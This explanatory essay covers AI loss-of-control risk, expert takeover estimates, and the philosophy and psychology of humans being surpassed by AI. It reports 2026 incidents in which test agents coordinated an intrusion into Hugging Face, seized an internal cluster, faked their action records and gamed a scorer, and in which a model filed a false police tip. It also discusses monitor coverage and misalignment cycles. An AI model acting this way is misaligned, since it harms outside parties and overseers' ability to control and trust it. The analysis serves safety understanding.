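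### Losing control without an escape

Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes in which an AI seeks power against its developers' wishes. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked.

According to this argument, institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. A government that treats its population badly enough risks strikes, emigration or an army that refuses to fire. If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions would depend less on people, and people would lose much of their influence.

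Humans could lose control to AI without anyone planning it. A company that replaces its managers with AI can undercut one that doesn't, and a government that uses AI to decide faster may have an advantage over its rivals. As wages shrink, governments would get more of their revenue from AI companies and have more reason to listen to them. Some states that rely on oil revenue already depend little on their citizens' taxes and are often less accountable to them. These changes could reinforce one another, since economic power brings political influence, and both shape what people read and believe. People might still have elections and a comfortable income, but no longer be able to change society's direction.

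This argument differs from the standard one in almost every step. It doesn't require superintelligence, hidden goals or a moment of escape, so a company could completely solve the problem of misaligned AI and still contribute to the loss of control. It also makes slow progress less reassuring, because although gradual change gives people time to react, each step may look sensible and be hard to reverse.

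One objection is that AI systems that really served people would warn them about losing control and help them prevent it. But a warning doesn't remove the competition, because a company that sees the danger may still lose customers if it alone holds back. A better objection is that laws can change the competition, as they did with child labour, and that people would have decades to pass them. Whether they would do so depends on how much political power they still had by the time the danger was obvious. It is also unclear whether humanity as a whole would lose control or a small group of owners would keep it, though the difference might be slight for nearly everyone else.

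### Where experts stood in late 2026

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its safety committee. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made early chatbots follow instructions, and later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and to turn out safe.

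In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His two main reasons were that automated AI research might soon set off an intelligence explosion, and that training agents to maximize reward could teach them to undermine human control and hide that they had done so. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said the numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a model.

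By November, Christiano's estimate was higher. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down. If only a superintelligence could take over, these figures imply a more than 30% chance that one built in a race would do so. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he changed his view partly because AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

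Christiano's figures also depended on the question. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes a lecture from the same month in which Christiano put the chance of AI disrupting ordinary life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage, at "maybe 20 percent". For the fastest possible path, he compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip.

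Other AI researchers gave similar warnings. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Semafor reports that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", though MIRI notes that in 2024 he had said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Pachocki gave no probability, but wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

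LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He gave his reasons in Seoul in October (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that current AI is not intelligent enough to control humanity and, apart from mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know. He expects gradual progress in many fields, and thinks that with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. His exceptions are a problem for his argument, because mathematics and software are much of what AI needs to improve its successors. His comparison with jets also assumes that engineers will be able to test a superintelligence as thoroughly as they test an engine.

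The machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He thinks many of the young people who raise the alarm are naive and have little engineering experience. That may be true of some, but not of Hinton, Christiano or Pachocki. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on the public. Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom were making the argument long before those companies had products to sell.

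The warnings of autumn 2026 come from people who chose to speak, so they are a poor guide to what most researchers think. The October 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues is broader but older. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of AI leading to human extinction or something equally bad. Most respondents also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Their expertise in building AI does not make them experts on what a superintelligence would do.

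El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment in any AI system. He adds that chatbots flatter their users, which looks more like excessive deference than a pursuit of power, and that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and the concentration of power. But flattery is weak evidence of safety, because a model that flatters is pursuing approval when its developers wanted honesty. He was right to ask for observations, though his evidence ends in November 2025 and many more became available in 2026.

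## What incidents in 2026 show about losing control

The best documented of these incidents is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have each published an account of it.

### What OpenAI's agents had to do

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received software with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran without the safeguards that protect its public products because the company wanted to see their full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

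Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way.

On July 8 an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. The request grew into a message board that about 1,200 agents used, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got in by combining software flaws with login credentials that users had left exposed online.

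The agents could have received full marks without doing any of this. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for every task, and OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they obtained it. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed that a scorer would check, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scorer.

### The harm, and who noticed it

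OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) says they also reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the public models and datasets the company hosts. Such tampering could have spread the damage to its users. Other agents attacked OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research cluster by July 19. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

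Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, through its AI-assisted monitoring, and it shut the agents out on July 13. When it disclosed the attack three days later, it had told the police but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had missed or misjudged several signs before it detected suspicious activity on July 19. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on July 21.

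| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the board |
| June 27 | An alert that led to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents had crashed an internal service and gained administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
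| July 19 | Unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

The June decision to let the test continue was a failure of judgement, because the responders had already found the message board. OpenAI also had a tool that monitors models' chains of thought, but was not running it on these tests. The company calculates that the tool's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

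People were only partly responsible for ending the attack. METR found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on July 12, a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended those runs, but they do not know what it was.

OpenAI then locked away the model responsible for most of the activity and paused some training. In late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized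 actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused or slowed some of their work, but neither stopped altogether.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's models caused trouble without escaping. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises the report that Anthropic published on October 9. The company had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

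On July 18 the model reached a page with a police tip form for an unsolved murder. It wrote in the form that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

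The same report describes Claude models exploiting flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions to reach data that the owners charged for. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

Anthropic's earlier precautions had concentrated on keeping models inside their tests. In August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new system that blocks a model when it tries to break out or unexpectedly gains internet access. Anthropic had also searched recent tests for escapes. Neither measure would necessarily have caught the false tip, since the model was supposed to have access to the live web.

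### Degrees of loss of control

Apollo Research distinguishes three degrees of severity: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Pistillo and colleagues define bounded loss of control as an event that could significantly affect national security and cause great damage or suffering, but that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. By implication, a deviation is less serious, and people cannot contain a strict loss of control.

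None of these incidents was a strict loss of control. The false tip was a deviation, because it wasted little police time and the model was not resisting anyone. Pistillo and colleagues describe the incidents of 2026 as the first real-world series of bounded losses of control. The Hugging Face attack fits that description mainly because of what the agents could have done with their access. Measured only by the known harm, it would be closer to a serious deviation.

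This scale measures damage and whether people can contain it, so it explains little about why they lost control. OpenAI could stop its agents once it tried, but for most of July it did not know it needed to. When it intervened on July 5, it fixed the service but not the agents' behaviour, and they had a new message board a day after testing resumed.

### How oversight weakens

People cannot watch most of what agents do, and the share they watch shrinks as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's monitors flag 100,000 records each week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 records a week, at most one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of its internal coding agents are sent for review.

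A low share can be acceptable if the monitors choose well. No company has published the important number, which is how many serious problems get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from US airport security, which projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to see how many they miss. AI companies have tested their automated monitors in a similar way but have published no such test of their human reviewers.

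Even a correct alert may come too late. In another incident, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident at 50 a week would take about two years, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review about 1,300 transcripts in its own investigation, because three people could not read them all in six days. Many were millions of words or word fragments long. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent submitting malicious code under an innocent label without making clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that Sol was lying, but was not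 confident that it would have noticed if Sol had been.

Pistillo and colleagues expect oversight to get harder when agents choose research questions as well as carry out the research. A reviewer can test whether code runs, but will find it harder to tell whether an agent had a bad reason for proposing a line of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to find mistakes in it.

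#### The misalignment cycle

The worst outcome that Pistillo and colleagues describe is a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent helps to train the next model and passes on its flaw, for example by corrupting the training data or the reward system. It also sabotages the tests that should reveal the problem. The company then uses the new model to help develop its successor. Each generation is more capable than the last, so the same flaw can do more harm. The cycle requires only enough influence over training and testing, so it could happen without an intelligence explosion or fully automated research.

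OpenAI's account contains a weaker example of a bad habit entering a model through training. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly probed the limits of their surroundings, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this reinforcement may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the July tests. The case shows that developers can strengthen a dangerous habit without realising it. Nobody has shown that an agent was trying to shape its successor, so this was not a misalignment cycle.

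The cycle would make the flaw worse only if each generation passed on more of it than developers removed. No published evidence shows this happening. Developers who find the flaw can retrain the model or return to an older one that doesn't have it.

### An early instance, or a score taken too literally

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI used the same phrase. There is a good case for seeing the attack as an early instance of what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, which is that AI systems will gather resources because they may be useful later. METR had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, but also that 66 had a broader interest in credentials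 or shared infrastructure.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Yet when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. A few refused because they considered it unethical. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though METR found only small tests of the technique.

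Some agents volunteered to run experiments that could end their own run or make success impossible, so that others could learn from the result. This is hard to explain if each agent was only pursuing its own score. However, many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag they had not earned, so they thought they had little to lose.

On the other reading, the attack was an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to get a reward. OpenAI compares the attack to a game-playing AI from about a decade ago that circled a boat-racing course collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved, which make up only 22% of the benchmark. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong,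 one reader argues that the benchmark was a significant cause, because agents were told to hack and many then had no legitimate way to succeed.

The agents also did little to hide from people. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They tried to fake their actions for the scorer but left their reasoning visible. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait. The agents that agreed to end their own runs were not trying to preserve themselves either, although instrumental convergence predicts self-preservation only where it serves an agent's goal.

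Reward hacking better explains why the attack began. It also fits the theoretical danger, because Bostrom's paperclip maximiser likewise does what its goal literally requires. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the company for seeing its problem as mostly prosaic, but a prosaic cause can still be dangerous if it persists in more capable systems. The useful disagreement is about whether the behaviour depends on a particular kind of task or comes from a general tendency, produced by training, to gain access and get around limits.

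### What would tell the two apart

Researchers could give the same model tasks that it can solve, or reward it for reporting that a task is impossible. If the break-ins stopped, that would favour the narrower explanation. If agents still collected credentials they had no use for, that would suggest a general tendency. Researchers could also check whether agents keep their access after finishing a task, resist losing it, or begin to conceal their reasoning when they expect people to read it.

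OpenAI reported that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The result does not show why the tendency fell. The instructions may have removed the reason to cheat, or they may have suppressed a tendency that would return in an unfamiliar situation.

METR could not run such experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The company said its own researchers had no access either. The agreed scope also excluded the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, as well as how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The two readings differ most on these questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges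 independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones and how they arose in training.

### Why superintelligence remains an open question

The agents at Hugging Face were far from superintelligent. They misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, interfered with one another's work and left a long written record of their plans. Stopping them is therefore poor evidence that people could stop a system that made none of these mistakes. The attack is also poor evidence that such a system would try to take over, since these agents were trying to pass a test and most ran for no more than a few days.

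Believers and sceptics should both have expected an incident like this once companies gave capable agents impossible hacking tasks and switched off the safeguards. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence would escape control. If such an incident was 90% likely assuming a superintelligence would escape, and 80% likely assuming it would not, the news should raise their estimate only to about 11%. It should change their opinion of how well AI companies contain their current agents much more.

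More incidents of the same kind would not necessarily show whether a superintelligence would escape human control, because the known incidents are only those that somebody noticed. A lack of incidents would not show that a superintelligence was safe, since one that could hide its intentions might also cause none until it was too late to stop it.

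## The claim that AI dethrones humanity, after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud

A superintelligence that stayed under human control could still change how people see themselves. Writers who expect this often add AI to a list of scientific discoveries that supposedly humbled humanity. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, published the original list in 1917.

### Freud's three blows and a fourth

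The essay, translated as *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (Freud, 1920), tries to explain why people dislike psychoanalysis. Freud thought the dislike was emotional, because people resist ideas that hurt their self-love. He argued that science had badly hurt this self-love three times. Copernicus removed Earth from the centre of the universe, a position people had taken as a sign of their dominance. Darwin showed that humans descend from animals. Psychoanalysis then showed that much of the mind is unconscious, so "the Ego is not master in its own house". Freud considered this the most painful of the three.

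Freud knew that none of the three ideas was entirely new. Aristarchos of Samos proposed in the third century BC that Earth moves around the sun, and Schopenhauer had written about an unconscious will. Freud thought the first blow to human pride came only when people generally accepted Earth's motion. He also thought that people had developed their pride in being separate from animals, which Darwin hurt, fairly late, since children don't share it.

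Freud stood to gain from telling the story this way, because it made his own work the climax of modern science and let him attribute his critics' resistance to wounded pride. But someone might reject psychoanalysis because the evidence for it is poor. Arguments about AI often attribute doubt to wounded pride too. A person who doubts that a chatbot thinks may be protecting their ego, but the doubt may also be correct.

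The historian Bruce Mazlish added machines to the list in a 1967 essay, "The Fourth Discontinuity", later expanded into a book. He argued that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each removed a supposed break between people and something else, and that the break between people and machines remained. He attributed much of the distrust of technology to people's refusal to give up this last break. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), the philosopher Luciano Floridi credits the fourth change to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He argues that people have lost their privileged position in processing information and should see themselves as informational organisms that share their environment with artificial agents.

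Neither version requires a superintelligence. Mazlish claims that people and machines are continuous, which could be true even if every machine were stupid. Floridi denies that today's machines are intelligent and thinks they succeed at tasks without understanding them. Müller comes closer to the fear of the singularity when he writes that AI challenges the view of humanity "as the intelligent and dominant species on Earth". But he combines two beliefs, that humans are the intelligent species and that they are the dominant one, and either could be false while the other is true.

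### Turing's consolation and Kissinger's worry

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing answered several objections to the idea that machines could think. The one he called "heads in the sand" was that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. Turing thought this too weak to need refuting and suggested that its supporters needed consolation instead, perhaps from the transmigration of souls.

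Turing was right that an unpleasant conclusion can still be true, but his joke doesn't settle whether the consequences would be dreadful. He also suspected that the objection would appeal most to intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. If so, the people who write about dethronement may be the ones who would feel it most.

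In his 2018 article "How the Enlightenment Ends", Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, wrote that people had "generated a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy". As Müller summarises it, Kissinger thought democracy would face a fundamental problem if people relied on a system that is supposedly superior to them but cannot explain its decisions. Citizens who follow such a system's advice only because it is usually right are deferring to an authority, even if the advice is excellent.

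Müller mentions a reply by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who suspect a double standard, because people often can't explain their own decisions well either. That is a fair point, but judges and ministers at least have to give reasons that others can attack. AI can sometimes give such reasons too. When it proves a theorem, mathematicians can check each step, even if they could never have found the proof. Kissinger's worry is more serious for economic or military advice, which nobody can check in this way.

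### The argument as premises

The dethronement argument is easier to assess in steps:

1. People base their worth, or what makes them distinctive, on being the most intelligent beings on Earth.
2. AI becomes more intelligent than people.
3. People therefore lose that basis.

This follows, but "dethroned" usually suggests that people would have nothing else to base their worth on, which requires a further premise.

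The second premise is already true in some fields, as mathematicians found in 2026. It could be true of intelligence as a whole only if intelligence is one quantity, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny. But a sceptic can grant this premise and reject the argument, because the first is at least as doubtful.

Some evidence for this claim comes from a survey described in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*. Students listed characteristics they thought only humans have, including intelligence, reasoning, language and the more complex emotions. But the article also describes the psychologist Nick Haslam's argument that the traits that set humans apart may differ from those at the core of being human. Affection for one's children is central to most human lives, although many animals seem to have it too. The students could have thought that only humans reason without thinking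 that reasoning gives a human life its worth.

Pothos and Widdows (2026), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace the prestige of written intelligence in Western societies to a principle that began in theology, "in the beginning was the word". Chatbots challenge this tradition because they seem to use language as well as people do.

The traits people consider distinctively human also depend on what they compare themselves with. The psychologist Benoît Monin, whom Simmons (2023) interviews in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, says that people emphasised language, reason and logic when they compared themselves with animals. Those traits are less useful for telling a person from a computer. Hunger and fear of death are much better for that purpose, but they don't distinguish people from apes.

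### Whether Copernicus demoted anyone

Freud's list makes AI look like the next step in a series, so it matters whether the first step happened as he described. In *The great Copernican cliché* (2001), the intellectual historian Dennis Danielson argues that it did not. He explains that in Aristotle's physics heavy matter moves towards the centre of the universe, and Earth is there because it consists of the heaviest element. Medieval writers therefore usually thought of the centre as the lowest place, not as a throne. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides wrote that things become darker and more inert the closer they are to the centre, and Dante put hell there, with Satan frozen in ice at the midpoint. Even Giovanni Pico, in what became known as the *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, described Earth as "the excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world".

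Copernicus's supporters could therefore present his theory as raising Earth's status. Galileo wrote that Earth was not "the sump where the universe's filth and ephemera collect" and that it lit up the Moon just as the Moon lit up Earth. Johannes Kepler thought people had the best view in the universe because they travelled on a planet whose orbit lay in the middle of the others. He pitied any inhabitants of Jupiter and supposed they had received four moons as compensation. Physics Today (2007) describes Copernicus's theory as moving people closer to the heavens.

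Danielson finds that writers began linking Earth-centred astronomy to human vanity in about the 1650s, more than a century after Copernicus published his theory. The French populariser Bernard de Fontenelle praised Copernicus for humbling mankind, and Goethe later wrote that Earth had to give up the "colossal privilege" of being the centre. Danielson suspects that the story that Copernicus humbled humanity became popular because it flattered modern people by letting them feel superior to their supposedly conceited ancestors.

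Danielson's evidence comes mostly from scholars and poets, so it shows little about how other people felt. He acknowledges that many found the new astronomy bewildering. Pascal, for instance, wrote that the silence of infinite space frightened him. Danielson argues that losing a feeling of security is different from losing importance. But by Fontenelle's time people could experience the theory as a loss of importance, even if their ancestors had not. In Fontenelle's dialogue, a lady who learns of the new system complains that Copernicus "had no great kindness for the earth".

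Copernicus's theory did not determine how people felt about their place in the universe, and the same may be true of AI. In *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of a council of public thinkers, Boyd asks whether turning sand into machines that begin to surpass us should exalt or humble us. The facts allow either answer, though Kepler would probably have been proud of the machines.

Darwin fits Freud's account better, since many of his contemporaries did object to sharing ancestors with apes. But people humbled by Darwin could still say that humans were by far the most intelligent animals. AI could take away that consolation, which is a good reason not to treat it as another instance of the pattern.

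### Worth that does not depend on rank

Religious thinkers have long denied that people's worth depends on intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that the Vatican published in January 2025, says that a person's worth rests on being created in the image of God, not on skills or cognitive achievements. In a 2026 message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications, Pope Leo XIV similarly described human faces and voices, which AI can now imitate, as sacred and as signs of each person's unrepeatable identity. On this view, an imitation cannot make the original less valuable, even if it deceives someone.

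Immanuel Kant gave an answer that does not require Christian belief. He argued that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has dignity and no equivalent. Kant based dignity on the capacity to act on moral principles that one recognises as binding on everyone. This capacity is a form of reason, so he still partly tied worth to the mind. But in his view dignity has no degrees, so a better reasoner does not have more of it. If an AI had this capacity, it would have dignity too by Kant's account, and people would have no less.

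In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, makes a secular argument that the rhetoric of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. Calling a system superhuman because it performs tasks better than people do implies that being human consists of performing tasks. Few people think of their friends this way, but employers often value people mainly for the tasks they perform, and a philosophical argument won't stop them from doing so.

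*Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* distinguishes two kinds of dignity. Dignity as intrinsic worth is unconditional, so AI cannot reduce it, although people can use AI to treat someone as if they had none. People can lose dignity as status through humiliation or a fall in social standing. A translator whose work a machine now does for free has the same intrinsic worth as before, but may have lost clients' respect and may feel humiliated. The claim that AI dethrones humanity is therefore wrong about intrinsic worth but could be right about status.

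### Being surpassed and being equalled

People who take pride in belonging to the only species that can reason would lose that distinction to a machine of ordinary reasoning ability, but those who take pride in being the best reasoners would lose nothing until a machine did better. The discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, which Freud says took away humanity's special position, did not confront people with anything more capable than themselves.

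The philosopher Günther Anders used the term "Promethean shame" for the shame that people feel before the perfection of the machines they have made. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* takes up his idea by having language models rate humans and AI. The models rated AI higher only on productivity, and humans higher on emotional perceptiveness and intrinsic worth, but only the difference in intrinsic worth held up in the main robustness checks. The result may reflect a pattern in human culture, but the models' training could also have produced it.

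Experiments suggest that people may sometimes see one another as less human when machines equal them than when machines surpass them. Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, reports that people who interacted with emotionally intelligent machines came to see the machines as more human and other people as less human. In one experiment that PsyPost describes, participants watched a robot dance with apparent emotion. They saw people as more mechanical or animal-like if the robot's abilities were comparable to a person's, but as more human if it had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision.

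The obvious explanation is that X-ray vision marks the robot as a different kind of thing, so people compare themselves with it less. A superintelligence that talked like a friend might not have that effect. *Artefacts of Change* suggests that humanoid robots could make people look for new traits that set humans apart, or adopt a more mechanistic view of human nature. The second response could do more damage, because people who thought of one another as machines might also treat one another worse, even if no machine had surpassed them.

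#### Consciousness as a remaining basis

An AI might prove theorems without experiencing anything. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Müller quotes, asks what will happen when "non-conscious but highly intelligent algorithms" know people better than they know themselves. Such algorithms would hurt people's pride much as Freud's idea of the unconscious did, because people would no longer be the best judges of their own minds. But people would still have conscious experience, which the algorithms would lack.

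Consciousness also seems a better basis for worth than intelligence. It matters how we treat a being that can suffer, even if it can't do arithmetic. However, consciousness would not make humans unique, since many animals are probably conscious, and there is no agreed test for whether an AI is conscious.

*Free will as structured unpredictability* proposes that free will would remain distinctively human if machines replicated intelligence. According to the article, humans conceive, desire and initiate, while machines interpret and optimise. But it adopts this distinction as a "normative axiom", not a settled empirical claim. Evidence about what machines can do therefore cannot refute the distinction, but treating it as an axiom gives doubters no reason to accept it.

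People's beliefs about machine consciousness can change without new evidence about the machines. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants used an AI that sought a relationship with them. Using it for a month raised their impression that AI seems conscious by 11 percentage points and their belief that it is conscious by about 5 points, though most still thought it was not. After a single exposure, the belief had risen by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

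### How people respond to news about AI

Psychologists have tested whether people change their idea of what is human when AI improves. Most start from social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and how those groups differ from others. When another group catches up in one respect, people may start to value a different trait of their own group.

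After an AI defeated a human Go champion, a preliminary study in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020) indicated that the defeat threatened people's view of rationality as a human trait. In three experiments, participants prompted to compare humans with machines tended to rate alternative traits, such as emotional responsiveness, as uniquely human, or to rate humans as superior to machines in them. A fourth study found that people who felt humans had become less distinctive in the threatened traits valued the alternative ones more.

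Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 participants. They began with ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality or feeling love. A survey of 200 people supported this division. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes.

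Further experiments tested whether participants were guessing what the researchers wanted, or responding to any description of a non-human thing with human traits. Simply mentioning that AI was advancing produced the same effect. People gave more weight to love and personality but kept logic as part of being human, although Santoro and Monin had also expected them to downgrade the attributes they share with AI.

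#### A conflicting result from 2025

In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) did find such a downgrade in three experiments with 920 people in China. They focused on agency, the capacity to think and act, which they measured with seven abilities such as planning and communication. Participants rated each ability from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

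In the first experiment, 240 people read that robots had a lot of agency, read that robots had little, or read nothing. Those who read that robots had a lot gave an average rating of 4.65, about half a standard deviation below the 5.01 from those who read nothing, which is a moderate effect. Those who read that robots had little averaged 5.20. A second experiment, with 350 people, found a similar difference between those who read about highly capable robots and those who read about simple ones. It found no change in ratings for emotions and other experiences, which were already above 6.

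Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to a feeling that the boundary between humans and machines is blurring, but by their figures this feeling accounts for only about a fifth of the effect in the second experiment. When they manipulated the feeling directly in the third experiment, with 330 people, the rating of agency fell by just 0.21 points.

The rating scale is a larger problem. Participants rated whether an ability was more essential for humans or for robots, so the score can fall because people now think robots need to plan too, even if they think planning is just as essential to being human. Santoro and Monin asked only how essential each trait was to humans, which is a better test of the dethronement argument. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier studies used abilities such as computation, which people had long associated with machines. That may partly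 explain the difference, but Santoro and Monin's list also included language and logic.

#### Confidence and solidarity

Some responses to AI don't look like wounded pride. Reich and Teeny (2025) studied how AI-made work affects people's confidence in their own creativity, and PsyPost reports that people felt more creative after viewing content labeled as AI-made. They may have felt this way because they thought little of the AI's work, in which case the experiments don't show how people respond to being surpassed. Readers do judge creative writing more harshly when they believe an AI produced it, according to Dolan's (2026) *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

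Machines could also make people feel closer to one another. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested this in six studies with 3,312 participants. They reasoned that differences of race and religion might seem smaller beside the difference between humans and robots. In one experiment, 323 people read either that robots were taking more and more human jobs or that robots would never take most of them. Asked which of four groups they would not want as neighbours, those who read that robots were taking more jobs named an average of 0.38, compared with 0.59 among the rest.

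That difference is only about a fifth of a standard deviation and barely passed the usual test of statistical significance. There was also no neutral article, so the difference might have arisen because reading that robots were a fad increased prejudice. In later experiments, people given a subtler reminder of robots became more accepting of outsiders as leaders and family members. The last two studies suggested that this happened because they identified more strongly with all humans.

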